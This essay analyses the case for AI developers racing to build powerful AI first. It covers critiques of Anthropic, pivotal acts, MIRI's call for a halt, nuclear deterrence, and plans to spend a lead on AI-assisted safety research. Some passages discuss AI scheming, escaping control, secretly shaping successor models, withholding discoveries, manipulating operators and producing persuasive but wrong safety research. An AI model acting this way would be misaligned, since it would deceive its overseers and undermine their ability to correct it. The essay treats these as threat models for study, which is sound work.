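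Zarkesh gives the recent example of OpenAI publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text. Developers normally guard these figures closely, but sharing them could help developers agree on a pace. He calls the publication a true olive branch, but allows that OpenAI may favour a pacing scheme based on that measure because it would suit OpenAI. He worries that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to this and every other proposal, and will be unable to tell those objections apart from its commercial interests. *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also thinks distrust undermines the race to the top itself, because Anthropic's example carries less weight with companies it does not talk to or trust.

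One fair reply is that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it took safety too lightly, so their distrust began with experience. Another is that having a motive to believe something does not make it false, and OpenAI's staff have motives of their own. Zarkesh's theory also predicts that Anthropic would refuse to give up ground, and he credits it with refusing several times. Still, if a company's reason to exist depends on its rivals being worse, its opinion of them is poor evidence, so outsiders should judge premise 3.

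Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

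Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That figure is for AI in general, so it can't be used as an estimate of the risk from Anthropic's own system. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Hubinger's remark about the missing plan weakens the case for a race to the top more than his risk estimate does. Rivals can copy a safety method once somebody has one. Until then, the most valuable thing they could copy is restraint. Restraint spreads much less easily than a new policy document because it requires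 a company to give up far more.

The most public attack on Anthropic was *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised. It came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and that over 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center accuses Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, of weakening its safety policy, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, described the shared worry as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Zarkesh wrote something similar from inside the company a week later.

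The lobbying charge is the most contested of these. In October a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press, and critics objected that it would override a good deal of state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what the company ultimately wants passed. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this reply is inadequate because a company that circulates a draft is asking for what is in it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence against the charge.

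Safety researchers signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, so the signatures offer little guidance on what Anthropic should do instead. A defender of building first could accept the headline verdict that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", because the argument requires only that it be safer than whoever would take its place. But the statement singles Anthropic out on the different grounds that it uses a reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. That accusation is about honesty, and it would stand even if every rival were more dangerous.

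### "Someone else would do it anyway"

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the signatories, asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than others, and whether earning billions from it makes a difference, but he has no confident answer.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar predicament in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague can get him a job developing them, and if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked that George would have to set aside the convictions he lives by because of what someone else would otherwise do.

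But if only consequences matter, George's excuse works because there is only one job, and by taking it he keeps the zealot out. AI companies don't keep rivals out this way, because OpenAI and Google go on training their models when Anthropic trains one. "Someone else would do it anyway" may be true of the rivals' models, but Anthropic's is an additional model, which only a protective effect could excuse.

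Replacement does happen on a smaller scale. If a researcher turns down a job at Anthropic, somebody else will probably fill it, and investors who can't put their money into one AI company may put it into another. But replacement is rarely complete, because the next candidate may be slightly worse or may leave a gap elsewhere. Suppose a company contributes a tenth of the field's progress and others would make up 80% of its work if it quit. Its departure would still slow the field by 2%. That effect is small, but the company's influence on its rivals may also be small, and whether the excuse holds depends on which is larger.

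The excuse is also available to every developer. Marks wrote that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If five developers each continue because the other four would, all of them may be right about the others, but together they create the race that each treats as inevitable. A developer whose rivals reason as it does should therefore consider what happens if everyone who accepts the excuse acts on it, as well as what happens if it alone stops. It isn't obliged to stop alone, but it has a strong reason to offer to stop if the others will, and to make that offer easy to accept.

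Even if the calculation is favourable, the developer may not have been entitled to make it. Coxon objected that a private company should not make a decision this large in its internal chat, according to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*. The people who would die in a catastrophe include billions who have no stake in any AI company and never agreed to the risk. A developer might answer that these people would be in greater danger if it did nothing, but then it should be willing to show them its reasoning and let their governments overrule it.

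Soares draws a similar conclusion. He writes that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence takes on a greater one to do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*" that seem to make it necessary. He thinks Anthropic falls short, citing, among other evidence, a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, saying that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, and then described the chance of things going wrong as "not all that high". Coxon almost immediately rejected Amodei's description of his views.

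Anthropic has done some of what Soares asks. Amodei has proposed legislation that would slow the whole industry, including his own company, and Anthropic has delayed a training run without waiting for a law. No company will do "everything", and Soares would presumably settle for less. A more practical test, from Zarkesh's letter, is whether Anthropic would support a workable agreement that left it worse placed than OpenAI. A company that built AI only because others would build it anyway should be glad to sign such an agreement.

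## Being first in order to stop or dominate rivals

Leading by example works only on rivals who are willing to follow. If some will carry on regardless, the leading developer has to stop them, which requires an AI that can do something nobody can do today. The AI might perform a pivotal act, a single action that stops others from building AI that destroys the world, after which the developer could give up control. Or it might give the developer a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

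### The case for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Because chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. As in his earlier scenario, restraint by the large developers would only delay this. Preventing it would require halting all progress in hardware and software worldwide.

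Building a weak, safe AI doesn't stop other developers from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is also very safe, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. One developer must therefore use AGI to do something big enough to stop all the others while only a few have it. If people could do this without AI, they could do it now, so the AI must be able to do things that its builders could not work out themselves.

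Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. He does not advocate this, and calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power required. He uses it as a stand-in because he thinks every known pivotal act is too far outside accepted politics. He is unusually open about the level of ability a developer needs, but does not say what the developer would do with it. Outsiders can therefore ask how capable an AI must be to destroy every GPU, but can't check whether the real plan needs one almost as capable.

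Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict, to stop researchers from calling any useful project pivotal. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace a catastrophic one. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be valuable but not pivotal, while one that raised it from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. The entry also lists proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, as non-pivotal because it would leave the alignment problem unresolved.

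Using a limited AI to copy human researchers' brains into software would count as such an act. In Arbital's example, fifty researchers run at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each of them about 27 years of working time every day. They would still have to solve alignment, and might fail, but they would be working much faster than the rest of the world they were racing.

Yudkowsky would accept an AI for such a task if the chance of it killing more than a billion people were less than 50%. This makes sense only because he thinks the rivals' systems are almost certain to kill everyone. By the formula given earlier, if the rival's system carries a 99% risk of catastrophe and ours carries 50%, being first has to remove only about 1% of the rival's risk to break even. If the rival's risk is 20%, no amount of protection can justify our 50% risk, so someone who shares Yudkowsky's logic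 but puts the danger that low should reject such a system.

### The least dangerous plan

Alignment researchers use the term "minimality principle" for the idea that the first developer of a very powerful AI should choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from it. That plan may not be the one that sounds safest. Yudkowsky thinks that asking an AI to solve alignment is more dangerous than asking it to design microscopic machines, even though it sounds much safer. His reason is that an AI that could solve alignment would have to be good at writing AI code and modelling human psychology, and those skills would make it well placed to improve itself and manipulate its operators.

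The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based its 2017 strategy on this principle. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, reproduced the strategy in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. Humanity would need a stable period in which to decide what it wanted, so somebody first had to end the period of acute risk. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was for a careful project to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities needed for the job, and give it a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.

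This was a conditional version of the build-first argument. The project would need strong security, trustworthy leadership, a good understanding of how its AI solved problems, and a big enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

Yudkowsky also proposed a test of whether developers could align an AI at the level required. As Soares explains in *A central AI alignment problem*, the AI has to place on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, though not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires a very capable system. Producing strawberries and not something else shows that the developers can direct it. Stopping afterwards shows that it is corrigible, meaning roughly that it keeps its impact low and lets people correct it or shut it down. The strawberries stand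 in for a pivotal task of similar difficulty, which the AI must also carry out without doing anything further.

Soares expects alignment to fail before developers get that far. He compares AI development to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Once people were clever enough to understand this, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception. He thinks an AI's abilities will similarly carry over to unfamiliar problems, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not. One commenter replied that AI development differs from evolution in some ways, and that any successful alignment method would exploit at least one of these differences, so the analogy alone can't show which methods will fail.

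Soares admits that the prediction is hard to test in time. He does not count an AI's good answers to moral questions as evidence against the prediction, and he expects people who are sceptical now to stay sceptical until it is too late. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without such a failure, but he doesn't name the levels. The much stronger systems of 2026 therefore don't settle the matter.

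Other researchers question the strawberry task itself. Vanessa Kosoy, writing beneath Yudkowsky's post, argued that the hard part is the instruction to avoid undesirable side effects, because nobody has a simple definition of one, and that it might be easier to build an AI that works out what its user wants. Yudkowsky replied that this would be far harder, because the AI would have to infer what people want in situations unlike any they have faced, and a powerful enough AI can fool the people who rate its answers. The dispute matters for the minimality principle because, if Kosoy is right, giving an AI a narrow task does not make it easier to align. An AI that cared about people might even fail the strawberry test because it would go on to help them.

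### Whether a weaker act would do

"There are no pivotal weak acts," Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin*. He means that any act that would prevent every other AI from destroying the world is either something people could already do themselves or something only a dangerously powerful AI could do. Part of his evidence is that people have looked for a pivotal weak act and not found one, but this is fairly weak evidence because the search took place mostly within one small community. He also gives a better, more general reason, which is that preventing anyone, anywhere, from building something takes a great deal of power, and an AI with that much power would not be too weak to be dangerous.

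Arbital describes a very restricted AI that looks for proofs of mathematical statements people have chosen in advance. A simple program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only which statements are provable. Such a system might be quite safe, but nobody has found a statement whose proof would stop a rival. According to the entry, MIRI would make this kind of AI a research priority if somebody found one.

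Still, the claim depends on a demanding idea of success, because a pivotal act has to end the danger or come close. A developer whose own system is reasonably safe can justify building it by achieving much less, since halving the risk from a single rival may be enough. Repairing the software of power grids and hospitals before hostile AI can attack it could save many lives, even though it would not be pivotal by Arbital's standard. Yudkowsky could reply that new rivals will keep arriving and that partial protection eventually fails. This reply is a good one if nobody uses the extra time to do anything better.

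A wide range of systems also lies between those too weak to do harm and those that could kill everyone. Some might be dangerous if left alone but useful under close supervision. Yudkowsky compares an AI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it safe. People do run reactors, but they learned how partly from accidents they survived.

Yudkowsky points out that an AI could not practise a pivotal act, such as destroying the world's chips, through a thousand failed attempts, because other people would notice. Both its skill and its good behaviour would have to carry over from safe training to a task it had never performed. Critics accept that training would differ from the real task but deny that this makes failure likely, since many things work in conditions their makers never tested. The main disagreement is over how much developers can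 learn from weaker systems, which matters for any plan that needs a very powerful AI to work the first time.

### One actor or many

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees that no weak act would be enough, and concludes that no single organisation should attempt a strong one. He argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that the intention alone does harm. If a company plans to destroy everyone else's chips, its rivals will fear that it will wreck the world by mistake and hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own. The company must also hire people willing to violate other companies' property and national borders. Its chief executive would then have to worry that one of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it to pursue their own idea of the greater good.

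Critch also expects such a team to quarrel as it grows, and to feel pressure to use its AI hastily before anyone can prevent it. In the earlier formula, the plan raises the risk from both the company's own system and its rivals' systems, perhaps years before the company can protect anyone.

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each carry out part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that can shut down computers running rogue AI. A company that imposed this system on the world by itself would be performing a pivotal act. If several companies and governments built the parts separately and installed them in different countries, nobody would have to seize control. Developers could help by showing outsiders what their systems can do, which might win support for regulation well before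 anyone has AGI.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that this sounded milder only because Critch had left out the details. He asked how the system would monitor every computer in the world, who would control it, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He wrote that he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be frank that such plans are scary. Other readers asked how the system would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker, and what would happen if it raised a false alarm about a computer in Russia or China. One suggested that any system complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for that AI to hack.

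These questions show that a pivotal process also requires a particular capability. The immune system would have to reliably detect dangerous AI on other people's computers, even when that AI tried to hide or interfere with the detection. Critch asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the outcome would be good enough, and he didn't promise that so many actors would manage to coordinate.

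But Yudkowsky's reply does not answer Critch's point about who should act. An inspector who enters a data centre under a law passed by parliament may use as much force as a company that secretly disables the same computers, but the data centre's owner can challenge the inspector in court, and other countries are less likely to mistake the inspection for an attack. A shared process also weakens the case for building first, because a country or company can contribute without leading the field.

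Yudkowsky has partly accepted this. In his preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he credits Critch with reminding him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, since people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. He adds that at least some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic seem to be the sort of people who would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

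### MIRI's call for a halt

MIRI no longer hopes that a careful project will build AGI first and end the danger. In a 2022 comment on Yudkowsky's post, Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue themselves. The following year MIRI turned to policy, aiming for an international halt.

MIRI has since drafted an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which aims to stop dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep the safe applications they already have. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says the agreement centres on limits on the scale of AI training, together with restrictions on certain research. In May 2026 MIRI (2026) repeated that if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman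 AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. By October MIRI was also collecting statements by the Chinese government that it was willing to engage on AI governance.

To stop its rivals with a pivotal act, a developer must learn how to make an AI capable of that act safe before the rivals finish theirs. MIRI thinks the most capable AI that developers know how to make safe falls far short of this. If so, a developer that built a capable enough AI first would cause the catastrophe before its rivals could. The developer could try to close the gap through alignment research or by finding a pivotal act that requires less capability. MIRI has tried both, and now wants governments to stop everyone without using advanced AI at all.

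MIRI's push for an agreement between governments fits awkwardly with the claim in *AGI Ruin* that humanity can't just decide not to build AGI. A working agreement would be much like a pivotal act that people could perform today, and Arbital had already listed a world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case of one. Yudkowsky's argument that a pivotal act must require powerful AI therefore assumed that governments would not cooperate, which MIRI is now trying to change. MIRI only needs to think that an agreement is more likely to work than alignment in the time available, even if reaching one is hard. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that checking compliance would be difficult, particularly when inspectors have to distinguish dangerous AI work from harmless work.

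Someone more hopeful about alignment could accept MIRI's comparison and still want to build first. They would need to say roughly what their AI would do to stop the others, how capable it must be, and why it would be safe at that level. In 2022 Critch was relieved to find that no successful AI company was planning a pivotal act on its own. That is reassuring about the companies' intentions, but it doesn't show what a leading company would do about a rival that ignored its example.

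### From AGI to world domination

Politicians and strategists usually imagine something broader than one act. Soares would have the first AGI do a limited task that ends the acute danger and then leave decisions about the future to others, whereas a state with a decisive strategic advantage could go on imposing its will. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of seeking this advantage expect AGI to automate most or all labour, large groups of AI systems to speed up technology and economic growth, and the resulting superiority to become military. Each step would require the AI to do something different.

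| Step | What the AI would have to do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| From AGI to rapid growth | Replace most scientists, engineers and managers, and eventually manual workers | New ideas still need factories, materials and people's cooperation |
| From growth to military superiority | Design better weapons and produce them in large numbers | Robotics and manufacturing may lag behind |
| From military superiority to domination | Overcome states with nuclear weapons without suffering retaliation | Those states can adapt, and nobody can rehearse the attack |
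| Throughout | Stay far ahead and under its owner's control | Theft, imitation, sabotage and misalignment |

The capability needed to stop or dominate rivals depends on how capable the rivals' AI is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering successive levels of AI. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If no single step is decisive, a state gains very little by reaching a level first, and it has to be many levels ahead to dominate its rivals.

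Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give several reasons to think that keeping a lead over rivals would be hard. Developers may get diminishing returns from more computing power and data, which would make it cheaper to catch up than to push forward. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique known as distillation, or steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. They considered it very unlikely that a company could reach level four or five within a few months.

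Anyone who stole a model would still need skilled staff and enough chips. If Parrack is right that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, China could run far fewer copies of a stolen American model than the United States could. The theft would narrow the gap without closing it. But a lead must be very large to allow domination, so losing even part of it might leave the leader unable to dominate.

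Yudkowsky's plan for using a lead requires similar secrecy. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he imagined a successful project doing much of its work without publishing, demonstrating or releasing any of the intermediate steps. He thought that if the project started keeping secrets only in the last months, competitors would already have nearly everything they needed and could finish about three months later. He also doubted that a company could keep an idea secret once 150 employees knew it. Leading AI companies sell access to their models and depend on publicity, so they would have to change a lot to become this secretive, whatever their AI could do.

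A rival that expects to be dominated could also sabotage or attack the frontrunner's AI project before it is finished. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by the research organisation RAND, Karl Mueller argues that this decision depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A state could therefore provoke an attack by seeming close to a decisive advantage, even if its AI would never have provided one.

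Turning technology into weapons also takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. In his chapter of the collection, the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI that has a brilliant design for drone swarms. The country must still build the factories, and its army must learn to use the drones, which involves thousands of decisions by people whose interests conflict. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country best reorganises its arms industry around AI, and that this depends more on its government and society than on the AI.

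That obstacle would shrink if robots ran the factories and AI systems made most of the decisions. But the developer would then need excellent robots and a government willing to hand over control, and it could have AGI without having either.

### Nuclear weapons

Fearon's main argument is that enormous wealth, a superb army and even the fastest economic growth would not allow a country to conquer a state with secure nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before it had nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun it unless another great power came to its defence. Its weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, although the United States has thousands more.

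Fearon writes that to overcome nuclear deterrence, an AI would have to let its owner either destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear forces so completely that the opponent could not retaliate, or defend almost perfectly against retaliation. He thinks both are unlikely. An attack would need a vast number of things to go right together and couldn't be tested in real conditions, so the AI couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success.

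An attacker could be very likely to disable any one nuclear weapon and still be unlikely to disable them all. If the opponent has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all of them is only about 13%. At 99.9% per weapon it rises to about 82%, which still leaves an 18% chance that the opponent could retaliate. The failures might not be independent, since disrupting an opponent's communications could affect many weapons at once. Fearon expects such disruption to be temporary, and thinks that states can make it much harder by isolating their control systems.

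The opponent would also have time to respond. It could build decoys, hide or move its weapons, and find ways of delivering them that a missile shield would not stop. It could also choose among its options at random, and even a superintelligence could not predict those choices without information about the random process. The leader's AI would have to overcome each of these measures as the opponent adopted it, so this requirement would also keep rising.

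Yudkowsky and Fearon both start from the fact that nobody can practise an act this large. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI must be extraordinarily capable, while Fearon concludes that no sensible leader would trust the act to work. Both could be right, in which case an AI might be able to disarm an opponent even though its owner could not be convinced of that beforehand.

Fearon concedes that AI could make a surprise attack on nuclear forces somewhat more likely to succeed, and that states might respond with costly and dangerous changes to how they control their weapons. He also accepts that it could help a country win a war against a state without nuclear weapons, or over territory that matters less to its opponent. If one side's AI could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the other side's communications, that side might gain a great deal in conventional war, at least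 for a time, though Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, the danger that most worries the safety-minded developers.

His argument is mostly about conquest, but a leader might want only to threaten a rival into shutting down its AI project. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more has an advantage even if it is weaker. A government that thinks AI will decide its survival would care very much about keeping its project, so the belief that makes racing seem urgent would also make the losing side extremely hard to coerce.

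This protects China far better than it protects a private company or a country with no nuclear weapons. An American developer with a big enough lead might be able to dominate other American developers. But its own government would surely object, and it still could not dominate the rivals that supporters of the state version of the argument fear most.

### If AI improves itself quickly

Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think that a small lead could become decisive. Suppose the leader automates its research three months before its rival, and this makes its progress ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made another thirty months of progress at the old rate. The gap in capability is then ten times as large, even though the lead is still three months. A state could get from level 15 to level 30 this way while its rival is still near the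 beginning. Amodei reports that AI systems across the industry have begun to improve their successors, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

Soares disputes the expectation that a slightly weaker AI belonging to a large state would stop any one system from taking control of the future. He argues that evolution changed brains gradually, yet humans soon outdid every other animal at flying fast and carrying cargo. If intelligence has thresholds of this kind, one more small improvement could make an enormous difference. Sceptics answer that natural selection was not directed at intelligence, or that humans pulled ahead because of culture and AI will have no comparable advantage over people, who already have culture.

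How far ahead the leader could get depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard as uncertain. Better algorithms might let AI advance quickly without many more chips, but those gains may diminish. Factory construction would not speed up as much as software research, and the rival would still have its nuclear weapons in the meantime.

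Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a very fast takeoff might leave nobody with a decisive advantage, because having one requires staying in control of the AI. The faster the AI improves, the less time its developers have to notice that it has stopped pursuing their goals. A state that kept control could still dominate its rivals, but it would need an AI that stays aligned through a rapid series of improvements, largely made by AI itself. That is at least as hard as the alignment problem that led MIRI to give up on a pivotal act.

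Supporters could reply that a superintelligence would find a way past every obstacle, even if nobody has thought of one yet. Fearon likens this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if we may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow, we can also imagine endless threats with no defence against them, and racing to get such godlike powers first would make little sense. No system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with these powers. A private developer that claimed to need such an AI would be even harder to trust, since it could overpower the governments meant to hold it to account.

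## Using a lead to make AI safe

A developer with a lead can also slow down and spend the time on safety research, which supporters call burning the lead. People alone could not do much in a few months, so AI would do most of the research. The developer would build an AI that is very good at research, stop making it more capable, and set many copies of it to work on alignment. Just before a less careful rival caught up, the developer would go back to building more capable AI.

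The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends the plan as a fallback. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades, but if nobody can arrange one, the careful companies will have only the time their lead gives them, and "they can spend it more or less wisely". SURA is his acronym for the opposing view, that a careful company must stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Alexander complains that people who hold this view have no plan if everyone else carries on.

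CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is already following a riskier version of the strategy, though Anthropic has not announced such a plan. In this version, the company gets as fast as possible to the most capable AI it believes it can control, uses up its lead at that point, and then "gamble[s] on a pivotal act". CA23 criticizes the strategy but grants that it is one of very few complete plans anyone has for making the world lastingly safe.

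The plan can work only if the AI is good enough to do the research and safe enough to trust with it, and the lead lasts until the research is done.

### From preparation to handoff

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked possible plans by how much political will they demand. In Plan C, a single leading company burns its lead without much help from governments. Greenblatt and a co-author later worked out the details in an alignment roadmap for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario by a group that forecasts AI. The roadmap has four phases:

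1. Preparation lasts until AI roughly triples the work that the developer's research staff can do. Until then, AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe by itself and too weak to transform safety research.
2. During mitigation and elicitation, AI is capable enough to be both dangerous and very useful. The developer keeps improving it while guarding against sabotage and learning how to get good safety research out of it.
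3. The pause begins when AI could run AI development without people, if only they could trust it. The developer stops there and works on making it trustworthy, using up most of the lead.
4. After the handoff, AI systems design and align their successors, deal with rivals and make the strategic decisions. They need the rest of the lead to do this carefully.

*The Checklist*, an earlier plan by an Anthropic researcher, is similar. It divides the work into three chapters according to how capable the company's strongest models are, and it also begins with preparation.

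The pause comes late because a more capable AI researcher gets more done in each month of it. But stopping late also means working for longer with a system that might escape control, so the timing makes sense only if the danger before that point is low compared with the danger after it. Greenblatt and his co-author would pause earlier if the developer's precautions were failing, or if its lead were long enough for two pauses. They would pause later if people could keep up with a smarter AI's research. They doubt this because they expect the pace of research by then to be limited by how quickly people can understand and check the AI's work.

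The handoff is the most alarming step. Greenblatt and his co-author hope that the AI, even if it is imperfect at that point, will be aligned and wise enough to make its successor a little more trustworthy than itself, so that errors shrink from one generation to the next. If it falls just short, the errors will grow instead, and nobody will be checking for them by then.

### Whether AI can do the research yet

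AI is already speeding up the research that makes models more capable. Amodei places this help on a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to make the calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other end, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon.

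Progress of this kind doesn't show that AI can do safety research, which is probably harder to automate. Greenblatt and his co-author find current systems better at coding and capabilities research than at safety work, although the two overlap. One reason is that success in safety work is harder to measure. A developer can score a training method by how much it improves a model, but has no comparable way to score an argument that a future superintelligence will stay honest.

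Safety research also depends on an unusual kind of judgement, which an AI trained on other problems may not learn. In the scenario Greenblatt and his co-author plan for, AI is still worse than people at judging which research is worth doing. That should worry a developer with little time, because a fast AI could run many experiments that answer the wrong question.

A developer may not be able to rely on a capable AI's findings about safety, even if the AI speeds up capabilities research. It might do excellent work on making models more capable and still undermine research that threatened its own goals.

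Greenblatt expects safety research to lag behind capabilities research. In one estimate for the roadmap, he raises the factor by which AI multiplies capabilities labour to the power 0.6 to get the factor for safety labour. When AI multiplies capabilities labour by three, it multiplies safety labour by about 1.9. When the factor for capabilities is fifteen, the factor for safety is only about five. The exponent is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, AI helps capabilities research more than the safety research it is supposed to rescue.

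Developers could directly test how well an AI does safety research. The roadmap includes proposals to test whether an AI can rediscover unpublished safety results, or distinguish normal models from ones that researchers have secretly made deceptive. Both tests have known answers, so developers could spot a failure even if the AI reported its results confidently.

### Trusting the researcher

A developer that uses its lead for safety work relies on AI to assess whether AI is safe. According to *What's the short timeline plan?*, a system will at some point speed up research a great deal, perhaps tenfold, and developers will presumably use it for safety work. If that system is scheming (pretending to share its developers' goals while working against them) and they can neither detect nor stop this, the outcome will probably be bad. The system could secretly instill its goals in the next model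 or withhold a discovery that would expose its scheming.

The plan isn't hopelessly circular, because supervised research requires less trust in an AI than running a company does. The developer can restrict and monitor the AI while people check its results. Researchers can also practise on models they have deliberately made misaligned. In one such experiment, a model expresses conservative political views only when it is confident that the user is conservative. Like a schemer, it behaves differently depending on who it thinks is watching, though it isn't plotting anything. A method that works on such a model may therefore fail on a real schemer.

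Once the developer has ruled out scheming, it can use ordinary tests of behaviour and improve the AI until the AI passes. If the developer does this before ruling out scheming, it may only teach a scheming AI to pass the tests.

An AI with no hostile goals could also fail its developers. If its training rewarded it for work that people approved of, it might learn to write persuasive but wrong safety research, especially on philosophical questions where persuasive arguments are easy to write and hard to check. Greenblatt and his co-author think AI systems already tend to be good at producing philosophy that looks valid but isn't. Research that wrongly reported safety would do more harm than research that plainly failed, because the developer would hand over with confidence. In the earlier formula, the developer's estimate of its own risk would fall while the actual risk stayed the same.

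### How long a lead each plan assumes

Greenblatt made rough guesses about how likely each plan was to describe the world, and about the chance that AI would then take over.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Lead available for safety | Chance of this situation | Risk of AI takeover in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, by international agreement | About ten years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | One to three years | 10% | 13% |
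| C | The leading company | Two to nine months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 15% | 75% |

Together these guesses imply a risk of about 38%. Apart from leaving Plan E, the largest improvement from one plan to the next is between D and C, where a few months of lead and a willing company reduce the risk from 45% to 20%. Going from C to A reduces it by another 13 points. If Greenblatt is right, even a short lead is worth having, which supports the build-first argument. But the company in Plan C, unlike the one in Plan D, also has leaders who will make large sacrifices for safety, so the extra months can't account for the whole drop in risk.

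In the later, more pessimistic roadmap, Greenblatt and his co-author write that with a lead of one to twelve months, AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. They still recommend the plan as the best option in a bad position, but expect companies to do something less sensible in practice.

CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month to use. If so, even a company as willing to use its lead for safety as the one in Plan C would have closer to the amount of time in Plan D.

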